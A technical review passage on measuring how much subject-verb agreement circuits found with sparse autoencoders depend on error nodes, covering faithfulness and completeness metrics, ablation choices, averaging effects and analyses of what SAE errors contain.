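Two scores then compare features with errors, and for both of them 1 is ideal. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them in words:

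- The replacement score is the fraction of end-to-end paths, from the input tokens to the output, that run entirely through features.
- The completeness score is the fraction of each node's incoming edges that come from features or input tokens and not from errors, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output.

In a hypothetical chain, a token feeds one feature, that feature feeds another, and the second feeds the output. At each of the three steps, 80% of the input comes from the chain and 20% from an error. The completeness score is 0.8, the fraction of non-error input at every step. The replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51, because a path counts only if it avoids errors all the way. With five steps, completeness would still be 0.8, but replacement would fall to 0.33.

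A comparison by Ameisen and colleagues shows the same pattern. On one prompt, cross-layer transcoders scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while transcoders that each reconstruct a single layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Single-layer transcoders tend to produce longer paths, which probably explains much of the gap in replacement scores.

These scores also depend on what counts as unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues count any node they prune from a graph as an error. On another prompt, pruning a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses versions of both scores from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. These versions give credit only to features in a group, so a feature outside the groups lowers the score much as an error would.

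A high replacement score doesn't mean the features could do the task without the errors, because the graph describes a model with the errors added back in. When Ameisen and colleagues left the errors out, their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model matched the original model's top prediction on only half of a set of test prompts. The scores also aren't specific to agreement. An error that promoted "has" and "have" equally would lower the replacement score of a graph for "has" but would not affect the agreement metric.

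### Scores over many circuit sizes

Faithfulness usually changes with the size of the circuit, so a comparison of two discovery methods at one size may depend on the choice of threshold. *MIB* (2025), which introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, gets around this by plotting faithfulness against circuit size and measuring areas on the graph. Let f(Cₖ) be the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a fraction k of the model's edges. The two benchmark scores are

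CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is ideal. Researchers estimate both areas by measuring f at a few sizes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) uses ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them.

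If f never exceeds 1, CMD equals 1 − CPR and adds no information. This no longer holds when a circuit outperforms the model. Suppose f is 0.5 for circuits with up to 10% of the edges, 1.2 between 10% and 50%, and 1 after that. CPR is 0.05 + 0.48 + 0.50 = 1.03, which is higher than the score of 1 for circuits that match the model exactly at every size. CMD is 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13, because it counts the excess as a mismatch.

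*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) accordingly suggests CPR for finding circuits that make a model perform well, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm behind a behaviour. CMD is better suited to studying agreement, since an explanation should include whatever pushes the model towards the wrong verb. However, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* points out that CMD gets worse when a method correctly identifies strong harmful components, because including them in the circuit lowers f.

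Both areas also give very little weight to small circuits. As long as f stays between 0 and 1, all circuits with under 1% of the edges together contribute at most 0.01 to either score. A method could therefore score well on the benchmark but still be poor at finding circuits small enough for a person to read.

### Four ways to treat the errors

The faithfulness and completeness formulas work for any set of nodes, so researchers have to decide which error nodes to include. Four choices are useful, each for a different question.

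| Treatment of errors | Question |
|---|---|
| Admit an error if its score exceeds the threshold | How well do the selected features and errors reproduce the behaviour together? |
| Keep every error, whatever its score | Can the errors do the task without the circuit's features? |
| Remove the attention and MLP errors from the circuit | How much does the circuit rely on what the SAEs miss in the outputs of individual layers? |
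| Remove all errors from the circuit | How much can the selected features do without the errors? |

By default, Marks and colleagues include in the circuit any errors above the threshold, and Arora and colleagues follow them. The resulting faithfulness score describes the features and errors together.

In one of their completeness tests, Marks and colleagues ablate features from the circuit, leave all the errors in place, and check whether the preference for the correct verb survives. If it disappears, the errors cannot produce it by themselves. This shows that the features are necessary, but not that they are sufficient. For example, if a feature passes the subject's number to an error, which then passes it to the verb, ablating the feature would destroy the preference even though the error is also necessary.

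Removing errors from the circuit instead tests how much the circuit depends on them. Marks and colleagues do this partly to make the comparison with neuron circuits fairer, because every node in a neuron circuit is a single number. They set each removed error to its average value rather than to zero. This disrupts the model less than running it on the SAE reconstructions alone, because anything an SAE misses in the same way on every sentence stays in place.

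If only the attention and MLP errors are removed, residual-stream errors can still carry the subject's number, so a high score on this test doesn't show whether the features are enough. If the residual-stream errors are removed too, features have to carry the number past every residual-stream SAE.

The drop in faithfulness after such a removal measures how much of the circuit's performance depends on the errors, but the same performance may also depend on the features. Suppose the circuit in the worked example contains some errors, and removing them lowers its metric from 1.025 to 0.75. Faithfulness falls from 0.21 to 0.10, so about half of the circuit's performance depends on the errors. If removing the features instead lowered the metric to 0.5, all of the circuit's performance would depend on them, and the two drops would add up to about 150% of the circuit's original faithfulness.

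## How much of the agreement effect runs through error nodes?

Researchers can measure how much a circuit depends on its error nodes by counting them, adding up their estimated effects, or ablating them and seeing how much performance is lost. These methods can give very different results, since a circuit with few error nodes may still fail without them. For agreement, Marks and colleagues have published counts of error nodes and curves of the lost performance, but they show summed effects only as shading in a diagram, without numbers. The curves are the most direct evidence. They suggest that the circuits in both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B depend heavily on errors in the residual stream and less on errors in attention and MLP outputs.

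### Counting the error nodes

The Pythia-70M circuit for agreement across a relative clause has 86 nodes, of which 69 are features and 17 (20%) are error nodes. Marks and colleagues name all 17 error nodes in the slides for a conference talk, using the example "The girls that the assistants hate".

| Token | Features | Error nodes | Where the errors are |
|---|---|---|---|
| girls | 48 | 8 | embedding; MLP 0, 1 and 4; residual stream 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
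| that | 5 | 4 | attention 2; MLP 3; residual stream 2 and 3 |
| hate | 16 | 5 | attention 4 and 5; MLP 5; residual stream 4 and 5 |

The errors lie along the same route as the features. Up to layer 3, the residual-stream errors are at the subject and the word after it. In layers 4 and 5 they are at the last token, where the model predicts the verb. Every layer has at least one residual-stream error above the threshold.

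A share of 20% is high considering how few error nodes there are. The five token positions from the subject onwards have 95 error nodes and roughly 9,500 active features. The circuit includes about 18% of these error nodes, compared with 0.7% of the active features, probably because one error node can combine many small effects.

The count also understates how much information the errors can carry. Each of the 69 features is a single number, but each of the 17 error nodes is a vector of 512 numbers, for a total of 8,704.

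The share of nodes that are errors also depends on the threshold. Marks and colleagues chose thresholds that gave circuits small enough to label by hand, with a faithfulness just above 0.2. Only 87 of the 95 error nodes can enter a circuit, because the other eight (the embedding and layer 0 MLP errors at the four words after the subject) are the same on both inputs. A lower threshold would add thousands of features but at most 70 more error nodes. In a circuit of 1,000 nodes, errors could make up at most 8.7%, even if the circuit depended on them as much as before.

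The Gemma-2-2B circuit for the same structure has 223 nodes at a threshold of 0.073, while the threshold for Pythia-70M is 0.1. Marks and colleagues break these nodes down by group in a diagram but do not state a total for the error nodes. Even with a total, the different thresholds would make the two models hard to compare.

### Adding up the effects

Every node in the Pythia-70M circuit has an estimated effect of more than 0.1 in absolute value, so the absolute effects of the 17 error nodes add up to more than 1.7 and those of the 69 features to more than 6.9. These minimums don't determine the error nodes' share of the total. If error nodes and features had the same average absolute effect, the share would be about 20%. If the average for error nodes were three times the average for features, it would be 42.5%.

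Even a full list of effects would not show how much of the agreement effect runs through error nodes, because nodes in successive layers can carry the same signal. Suppose the subject's number reaches the verb only through a feature in layer 2 and then an error node in layer 3, and the total effect on the metric is 3.0. Patching either node changes the metric by 3.0, so the two effects add up to 6.0. The error node's share of that sum is 50%, even though the whole effect passes through it.

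The shading in the diagram represents the sum of the signed effects in each group, so a group with strong positive and negative effects that cancel could look unimportant.

A cleaner measure would compare features and errors at a single depth. Everything that later layers receive comes from the residual streams at that depth, and under attribution patching the scores of the features and the error add up to the score of the whole vector. The errors' share at one layer would then be

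error share = Σ g · (ε_patch − ε_clean) / Σ g · (x_patch − x_clean)

where both sums run over the token positions. This avoids counting the same signal twice, although the share could still fall below 0 or exceed 1 if features and errors had opposite effects. Marks and colleagues do not report this ratio, but anyone with their SAEs could calculate it from two forward passes and one backward pass per sentence pair.

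### Removing the errors

When errors above the threshold stay in the circuit, about 100 nodes reproduce most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 reproduce most of Gemma-2-2B's. Neuron circuits need around 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to reproduce half of the performance. These figures are averages over the four sentence structures. The 86-node circuit for agreement across a relative clause has a faithfulness of only 0.21, so either faithfulness rises steeply just above that size or this structure needs more nodes than the average.

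The comparison with neurons makes feature circuits look more compact than they are. The 1,500 neurons are 1,500 numbers, fewer than three error nodes contain. For a fairer comparison, Marks and colleagues plot two more curves for each model:

- Without the attention and MLP errors, faithfulness falls, but the damage is limited.
- Without any errors, faithfulness falls severely, and even the best circuits have a much lower maximum.

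The maximum faithfulness that circuits reach without error nodes is more informative than the score of any one small circuit. A small circuit may score badly because the threshold excluded useful features. Lowering the threshold brings those features back, so if faithfulness still levels off well below 1, the missing error nodes are probably the cause. Marks and colleagues plot where the curves level off but don't give the values in the text, so the best-known result on error nodes in agreement circuits is qualitative.

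Neither curve shows the effect of removing the residual-stream errors alone. Marks and colleagues attribute the severe damage to these errors because it appears only when they are removed along with the attention and MLP errors. This is a reasonable inference, but some of the damage could come from removing all the errors together. If the attention and MLP errors were left in place, for example, a layer might be able to restore what a residual-stream SAE had lost.

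The curves also leave out the first third of each circuit. Marks and colleagues say in an earlier version of the paper that they measured faithfulness in Pythia-70M from layer 2 onwards. Five of the 17 error nodes come before layer 2, so the curves do not show how much the circuit depends on them.

In the opposite test, Marks and colleagues left every error node in place and ablated nodes from a feature circuit. Ablating just a few eliminated the model's performance, which shows that the errors are not enough without the circuit's features. Getting the same result with neurons took hundreds of ablations in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B. Both the features and the errors seem necessary, so no single percentage can divide the effect between them.

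### Why residual-stream errors matter most

The residual-stream SAEs in Pythia-70M are not unusually bad at reconstruction. The table gives the share of variance each SAE explains and, in brackets, how much the loss on ordinary text increases when Marks and colleagues replace only that SAE's input activation with its reconstruction.

| Layer | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
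| 0 | 92% (0.02) | 97% (0.10) | 92% (0.24) |
| 1 | 87% (0.03) | 85% (0.06) | 85% (0.45) |
| 2 | 90% (0.05) | 99% (0.11) | 96% (0.55) |
| 3 | 89% (0.03) | 88% (0.12) | 96% (0.58) |
| 4 | 83% (0.01) | 92% (0.14) | 88% (0.48) |
| 5 | 89% (0.02) | 96% (0.15) | 90% (0.55) |

On average, the residual-stream SAEs explain 91% of the variance, the MLP SAEs 93% and the attention SAEs 88%. But a residual-stream reconstruction adds about four times as much loss as an MLP reconstruction and about 18 times as much as an attention reconstruction. Loss is measured in nats (natural-logarithm units). An extra 0.58 nats lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by 44%, and an extra 0.24 nats lowers it by 21%.

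Marks and colleagues also report that the residual-stream SAEs "recover" 92–97% of the loss. These percentages make the reconstruction look much better because they compare it with setting the whole residual stream to zero, which greatly increases the loss. At layer 3, this adds roughly 12 nats, so a recovery of 95% still leaves an increase of 0.58 nats.

Residual-stream errors probably matter most because later layers receive the whole signal through the residual stream. Suppose the residual stream at the last token carries a grammatical-number signal of strength 10, and an MLP adds another 1. If the MLP's SAE misses a fifth of what the MLP adds, ablating its error leaves 10.8 of the 11 units, because the original 10 bypass the MLP. If a residual-stream SAE after the MLP misses a fifth of the combined signal, ablating its error leaves only 8.8 units for every later layer.

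Attention errors can be an exception, because only attention can move the subject's number to the last token. If an attention SAE fails to capture the signal at that step, the signal can't get there another way. In Pythia-1B, where a single head moves most of the signal, an SAE that failed to capture the number in that head's output could do great damage. Removing attention and MLP errors did limited damage in the two models that Marks and colleagues studied, so the attention features probably capture a good part of the number signal at this step. They don't capture all of it in Pythia-70M, where the attention errors of layers 4 and 5 at the last token are both in the circuit.

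Ablating the residual-stream errors at every layer is harsher still, because information about the subject's number then has to pass through one SAE after another. The evaluation covers about four layers in Pythia-70M and 17 in Gemma-2-2B. If each SAE lost a tenth of the signal that reached it and no layer replaced the loss, 66% would remain after four layers and 17% after 17. Real losses may not multiply this way, because if every SAE missed the same direction, the signal in that direction would be lost only once. However, *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* reports that the errors of many SAEs accumulate and nearly destroy a model's performance without error nodes.

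Poor performance without the errors does not prove that they contain the subject's number, because reconstructions may disrupt the computation by giving later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive.

### Two replications

*RelP* repeats the Pythia-70M experiment with relevance patching in place of integrated gradients. It uses the same SAEs and three of the four sentence structures, leaving out the simple one. The results closely match those of the original experiment. About 100 nodes account for most of the performance in feature circuits, while neuron circuits need about 1,500 nodes to account for half. Removing the residual-stream errors again reduces performance severely, and removing the attention and MLP errors reduces it less.

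The replication makes it unlikely that the result depends on how Marks and colleagues estimated the effects. Relevance patching produced somewhat more faithful circuits than integrated gradients once the attention and MLP errors were removed, so part of the loss on that curve may come from a poor choice of features. But the replication used the same model and SAEs, so it can't show whether the errors of other SAEs for Pythia-70M would do less harm.

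For Gemma-2-2B, Kutsyk and colleagues reproduced the curves for agreement across a relative clause, using attribution patching to select the nodes. They also tested removing only the residual-stream errors, which Marks and colleagues had not tried. This again did much more damage than removing the attention and MLP errors, so damage this large does not require removing all the errors at once. In their summary, they say that ablating the residual-stream errors "completely destroys" the model's performance.

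They also report some of the few exact numbers. On sentences where the model clearly preferred the correct verb, they mean-ablated the residual-stream errors at the last token in every layer except the final two, letting the features change in response. This reduced faithfulness to 0.13. Ablating the errors in layers 11 to 18 alone reduced it to about 0.3, while ablating them in shorter ranges within the first ten layers left it between 0.8 and 1.

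The weak effect of the early errors is expected because, in this circuit, attention moves the subject's number to the last token only at around layer 16. Before then, errors at that token have little number information to carry. The score of 0.13 shows that the model depends heavily on the later errors, but it doesn't mean that 87% of the effect reaches the verb through errors alone. Kutsyk and colleagues recovered much of the performance by restoring a small set of later features to their normal values.

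### Would better SAEs reduce the dependence?

In the earlier version of their paper, Marks and colleagues say that error nodes generally accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs. They suggest that this share could be used to measure SAE quality. This makes sense because a dictionary that captures more of the number signal leaves less of it in the error. But they judged SAE quality informally and gave no figures, and the remark does not appear in the published version.

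A fair test of this idea would be to train several sets of SAEs for one model and calculate the error nodes' share of the effect for each set, using the same sentences and metric. Comparing Pythia-70M with Gemma-2-2B would not be a good test, because the models and their SAEs differ in too many other ways.

Faithfulness with the errors included cannot be the measure of quality. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that error nodes create an incentive problem, because they let through information that the features do not encode. If a set of SAEs for Pythia-70M always output zero, each error would be the whole activation vector. For six-word inputs that all begin with "The", the 95 error nodes at the other five words would then form a circuit with a faithfulness of 1 and no features. That circuit would be about as large as the 100-node circuits that account for most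 of the model's performance. With the errors removed, the same SAEs would score 0.

Newer work on agreement still does not report what percentage of the effect runs through error nodes. The circuit in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (October 2026) consists of 18 neurons and one attention head, so it has no error nodes.

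## How far do the scores depend on the way they are measured?

Almost all the evidence that agreement circuits depend on error nodes comes from one method. Researchers mean-ablate nodes, skip the first layers of the model, and average the results over short sentences that share a template. A different method could make the dependence look weaker or stronger.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested a wider range of measurement choices than Zhang and Nanda had in a similar earlier study. They took three circuits published by other researchers and, without changing them, scored them in new ways.

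### Three published circuits, scored again

The first is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Its published score is 87% of the model's logit difference. Almost every part of the test turned out to affect that number:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of nodes | Higher |
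| Use activations from one other sentence instead of averages | Lower, though clearly so only for nodes |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Name the recipient second instead of first | Higher |

One of these tests uses the circuit as Wang and colleagues describe it, with specific edges at specific token positions. The median score on this test was well over 100%, so on a typical sentence the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full GPT-2 model did.

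The second circuit predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. Its score fell when the test applied the circuit only at the token positions it specifies, which suggests that much of the model's computation for this task happens at other positions.

The third circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With every activation set to its average, the model is right about a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. With activations from a sentence about another athlete, the model is never right, and neither is the circuit. The other athlete always plays a different sport, so the replaced activations favor a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues call the second method resample ablation, which is the same operation as patching.

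Resample ablation would be a harsh test for agreement too. If the replacement values came from the contrasting sentence, every ablated error node would push the model towards the wrong verb, whereas average values only remove the subject's number from those nodes. But the scores of the circuit and the fully ablated model would both fall, so it is unclear whether the faithfulness of a circuit without error nodes would go up or down.

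Even the correct circuit can depend on the ablation. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that other researchers compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection, or edge, carries only token positions. Replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, because the positions are always the same, but setting it to zero destroys the information, so the circuit needs this edge only under zero ablation. Earlier researchers had used the zero-ablation circuit as the standard, and three discovery algorithms failed to recover it fully. Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit without that edge, adapted all three algorithms to work on edges, and got perfect results.

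An agreement circuit scored with mean ablation likewise doesn't need to include whatever signals that a verb comes next. Error nodes may carry part of this signal, which averaging preserves because it is the same in every sentence. Mean ablation is therefore a lenient test of circuits without error nodes, since it only tests whether they can carry the subject's number.

### Nodes, edges and random circuits

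Marks and colleagues draw edges in their circuits but test only the nodes. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much this kind of test can hide. They extracted 75 circuits of attention heads and MLPs from five Pythia models, using a task in which the model has to copy a token from earlier in a random sequence. For each model they then scored the core, meaning the edges that appeared under all five of their input conditions:

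- With only the core's own edges intact, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the models.
- With all outgoing edges of the same components intact, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.99.

Testing edges instead of nodes lowered the score by 0.22 in Pythia-70M and by 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B, whereas it raised the score for GPT-2's name circuit. An edge test cuts more connections than a node test, so the result depends on whether the extra connections were helping or hurting the model's performance.

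For agreement, a node-level test probably favors circuits that contain error nodes. Any node in the circuit can receive influence along edges that the diagram omits. A feature can pass that influence on only through a higher or lower activation, while an error node in Pythia-70M can pass it on in 512 dimensions. Marks and colleagues report no edge-level scores, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

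Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones that had the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. The faithfulness plots for agreement compare feature circuits only with neuron circuits, not with random ones. A useful random baseline would have to match the number of error nodes as well as the total number of nodes. For the 86-node circuit in Pythia-70M, one could keep the 17 error nodes and replace the 69 features with random active features from the same layers. If faithfulness hardly changed, the error nodes would account for most of the circuit's score.

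They mainly studied whether different inputs produce different circuits. They drew the tokens from bands of common and rare words and ran the discovery algorithm three times on each band. The circuits differed between bands, but most of the differences did not affect what the circuits could do. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit did almost exactly as well on the other runs' test data as on its own.

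A smaller experiment on agreement gave a similar result. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied how common the subject noun was and put a noun of the opposite number between it and "is" or "are". The circuits again differed in structure but worked across frequency bands, and the edges that most bands shared recovered nearly all of the accuracy in all five models.

A faithfulness score may therefore be more reproducible than the list of nodes behind it. Marks and colleagues typically find a circuit from a sample of 100 sentence pairs. Another sample might bring different nodes above the threshold and so change counts such as 17 error nodes out of 86. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits of SAE features vary as much as the circuits they studied.

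### Averages, zeros and other sentences

In the three circuits that Miller and colleagues rescored, replacing ablated activations with averages tended to give higher scores than replacing them with activations from another sentence. The reverse was true of the copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose accuracy was between 0.42 and 0.96, depending on the model, with activations from another sequence, but between 0.14 and 0.68 with averages. With zeros, accuracy in the larger models fell to near chance. A likely reason is that the discovery algorithm had also used activations from another sequence, so it kept the edges that mattered under that kind of ablation.

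Marks and colleagues select nodes by patching between two sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, but they test the circuit with mean ablation, which also removes information about which noun the sentence contains and whether the attractor is plural. A node that carries only this kind of information has almost no effect under patching, so it is left out of the circuit and the test removes its information. An error node inside the circuit keeps its whole vector, including details that none of the circuit's features represent. This may give circuits with error nodes another advantage, but no one has measured it.

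Two ablation methods can change the same measurement in opposite directions. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* examines an SAE feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B that responds to repeated patterns. Setting one attention head to zero reduced the feature's activation by 57%, while setting it to its average raised the activation by 7%. The qualitative result held for three separately trained SAEs, but the experiment covers one layer of one model and the percentages come from a single run. It is still a good reason not to compare agreement scores that use different ablations.

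All of these tests switch off everything outside the circuit at once. A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* recommends having an adversary choose which nodes to ablate. A circuit that explains the behaviour should keep working when any set of nodes outside it is ablated, not just all of them. The commenter adds that the adversary needs restrictions, or it can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. One restriction is to make it choose a single set of nodes for a whole batch of inputs. For agreement, such a search could reveal circuits that score well only because the test also removes error nodes that work against the correct verb. It is unknown whether the search would lower scores more for circuits that include error nodes or for circuits that leave them out.

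### Averaging over sentences

Researchers can calculate faithfulness from average metrics, or calculate it for each sentence and average the results. The two can differ greatly, as this example with two sentences shows:

| | Full model | Empty circuit | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 / 4 = 0.5 |
| Sentence B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 |
| Average metric | 2.15 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.4 / 2.1 = 0.67 |

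Averaging the two ratios gives 2.25, which would mean that the circuit does more than twice as well as the model. Dividing the means instead gives 0.67. The average is so high because the model scores only 0.2 higher than its ablated version on sentence B, and dividing by 0.2 turns a small difference into a large score.

The ratio of means is itself a weighted average of the separate scores. If dᵢ is the full model's gain over the empty circuit on sentence i, and rᵢ is the faithfulness on that sentence, then

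ratio of means = Σ dᵢrᵢ / Σ dᵢ

Sentence A has a weight of 4 and sentence B has a weight of 0.2, so A gets 95% of the total weight. The mean of ratios gives each sentence 50%.

Miller and colleagues ran into this problem with GPT-2's name circuit. Wang and colleagues had averaged over sentences before dividing. Dividing for each sentence first gave substantially higher scores, and a few sentences had scores of tens of thousands of percent.

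The same thing happened with agreement when the AI Safety Camp team repeated the Gemma-2-2B experiment and averaged the scores of individual sentences. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.833 over 50,538 sentences. The team plotted the individual scores and found that most of the extreme values came from sentences on which the full model's metric was between −1 and 1. The fully ablated model's metric was in the same range, so the denominator was often close to zero.

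The team then kept only the 16,433 sentences on which the model was confident of the correct verb. Mean faithfulness fell to 0.526, but few sentences scored close to that mean. The scores formed two clusters, with the circuit working well on about half of the sentences and failing almost completely on the rest.

The outliers don't account for all of the fall. The filter removed two thirds of the sentences, and the circuit might do better or worse on those for other reasons. The ratio of means over all 50,538 sentences would be a cleaner comparison, because it keeps the sentences with a small denominator but gives them little weight.

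Outliers like sentence B shouldn't affect the original results much if Marks and colleagues' evaluation code follows their formula. They define each m as an average over the inputs and divide afterwards. The AI Safety Camp team makes no claim about the original experiment, partly because they selected nodes with attribution patching instead of integrated gradients.

The two clusters are a more serious concern, because a ratio of means would also hide them. If the model's gain is the same on every sentence, a circuit that recovers all of the gain on half of the sentences and none on the rest gets a faithfulness of 0.5, and so does a circuit that recovers half of the gain on every sentence. Only the scores for individual sentences can distinguish these circuits. The clusters might appear, for example, because the circuit works for plural subjects but not for singular ones, which would be easy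 to check.

Averaging ratios raised this circuit's score by about 0.3, though outliers could just as easily have lowered it. We can't tell from the published numbers whether the distortion is larger for circuits with errors or without them.

### The layers left out

Marks and colleagues leave the first third of each circuit out of the score. In Pythia-70M, this is the embedding and layers 0 and 1, which work normally whichever of their nodes the circuit includes.

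Every circuit benefits because the subject's number reaches layer 2 undamaged. Circuits without error nodes probably benefit most. Removing "all" the errors from the 86-node circuit removes only 12 of its 17 error nodes, because the other five come before layer 2. The early features would also work less well on new words than the early error nodes. The embedding SAE uses about three active features per token, so a feature that helps with "girl" may do nothing for "doctor". An error node contains whatever the SAE misses on any word, so it doesn't have this limit.

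The published curves therefore probably understate how strongly agreement in Pythia-70M depends on errors. The exclusion may matter less in Gemma-2-2B, where ablating short ranges of early errors at the last token did little damage. But that experiment didn't cover errors at the subject, where the early layers do most of their processing of number.

One way to include the early layers would be to test on new combinations of the nouns used to find the circuit. The score would then cover the whole path from subject to verb, but it would no longer show whether the circuit works for other nouns.

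The scores also depend on how many SAEs are inserted. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* places SAEs only in the residual stream, at intervals, and reports one circuit with 95% faithfulness and fewer than 20 features. That figure is not comparable with the curves for subject-verb agreement, because Marks and colleagues insert an SAE after every layer and on every attention and MLP output. With fewer SAEs, there are fewer error nodes for the signal to end up in, so a circuit without error nodes can more easily reach high faithfulness.

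### Few sentences of one shape

Small test sets make all of these scores noisy. Arora and colleagues test each circuit on 40 sentence pairs. Suppose a circuit works perfectly on half of all sentences and fails on the rest, roughly as the Gemma-2-2B circuit does. Individual scores then have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the standard error for 40 independent sentences is 0.5 / √40, or about 0.08. A true faithfulness of 0.50 could easily be measured as 0.34 or 0.66. For 16,433 sentences the standard error would be 0.004, although template sentences reuse the same words and so aren't fully independent.

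This noise doesn't consistently favor circuits that include reconstruction errors or circuits that leave them out. When researchers score both on the same sentences, some of the noise cancels out, so the drop from one curve to the other can be more reliable than either curve.

Calculating the averages from only a few sentences causes a different problem. Wang and colleagues had about seven per template, and Miller and colleagues found that the name circuit's faithfulness kept rising as they added more. An average over a few sentences still reflects those particular sentences, and ablation inserts it into every test sentence. A circuit without its error nodes has more nodes set to these averages than the same circuit with them, so its faithfulness may fall more. Nobody has tested this on subject-verb agreement.

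Templates put the same kind of word in the same position in every sentence, which makes position-specific averages possible. They also make the circuit's task easier. When every sentence has the form "The girl that the teacher sees", the averages already encode that a relative clause runs from the third word to the sixth. In ordinary text, the model has to compute this from the sentence. If error nodes help with that computation, template sentences hide their contribution, which again favors circuits without error nodes.

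The test sentences also use a narrow vocabulary. Marks and colleagues reuse the nouns of Finlayson and colleagues and keep only verbs whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens in Pythia. Such verbs tend to be common. An SAE has seen common words far more often in training and may reconstruct them better than rare ones. If so, scores on these sentences would underestimate the role of errors in agreement with unusual nouns. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied how common the subject was in their agreement experiment, but their circuits consist of attention heads and MLPs, so there are no error nodes to compare.

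## What do the error nodes contain?

Faithfulness scores show that agreement circuits depend on their error nodes, but not why. An error node might carry the subject's number in a form that the SAE never learned, or it might only keep the activation close to what later layers normally receive. Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, listed some early possibilities. Researchers might simply be bad at training SAEs, SAEs might need more active features per token, part of the signal might be too dense for them to learn, or their basic assumptions might be wrong. Later work suggests five more specific candidates:

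| Candidate | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Features not yet learned | Larger or more specialised SAEs reduce the errors' effect on the verb |
| Features built up over several layers | Errors in earlier layers hold partial versions of a feature that a later SAE captures |
| Redundant mechanisms | Removing the errors does little damage, because the main path runs through features |
| Dense or nonlinear structure | Part of the error remains however large the dictionary becomes |
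| Distortion by the SAE | Part of the change in the error has no counterpart in the model's own activations |

More than one of these can be true of the same error node, since in Gemma-2-2B each node is a vector of 2,304 numbers.

### How predictable the errors are

If an SAE fails to learn some features, its errors should be easy to predict from the activation. Suppose an activation x = (x₁, x₂) has two coordinates and the SAE has learned a feature for the first but not the second. The error is then (0, x₂), which is a linear function of x. With many missing features, the prediction gets worse because their directions overlap, but a linear map can still recover much of the error.

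Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for this pattern in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using publicly available SAEs. They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. On 150,000 of these activations they fitted the matrix L that best predicts the error:

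ε(x) ≈ Lx

They then measured R², the share of the variance that the prediction accounts for, on the remaining activations. R² ranged from 15% to 72% for the error vector, depending on the SAE, and from 70% to 95% for a similar prediction of the error's squared length. They summarise these results by saying that about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm (its length) can be predicted.

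SAE errors are therefore far from random. SAEs reconstruct particular kinds of activation poorly, and larger SAEs mostly do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Shrinkage alone does not explain why the prediction worked. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, and an SAE that always output 0.9x would have an error of exactly 0.1x. But if shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would point in the same direction as x, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction.

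The rest of the error, ε(x) − Lx, is the nonlinear error. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, it made up a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as the dictionary grew, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. In some other layers it fell slightly. Engels and colleagues suspect that it consists less of unlearned features, for several reasons:

- Its length was harder to predict from the activation than the length of the linear error.
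- A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error.
- The features of the SAE trained on nonlinear error were about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test.
- A slower and more thorough search for the best combination of features reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

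Another version of the paper also proposes "introduced error", which the SAE itself creates. But the measured differences are fairly small. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Nonlinear error can also contain information about the input. Suppose that a "plural noun" feature switches on only when its strength exceeds 1. Until then, the whole signal goes into the error. The error rises with the strength up to 1 and then drops to zero, so no linear map can predict it fully. Yet at a strength of 0.8, the error still shows that the noun is plural, which is the information needed to choose the verb form.

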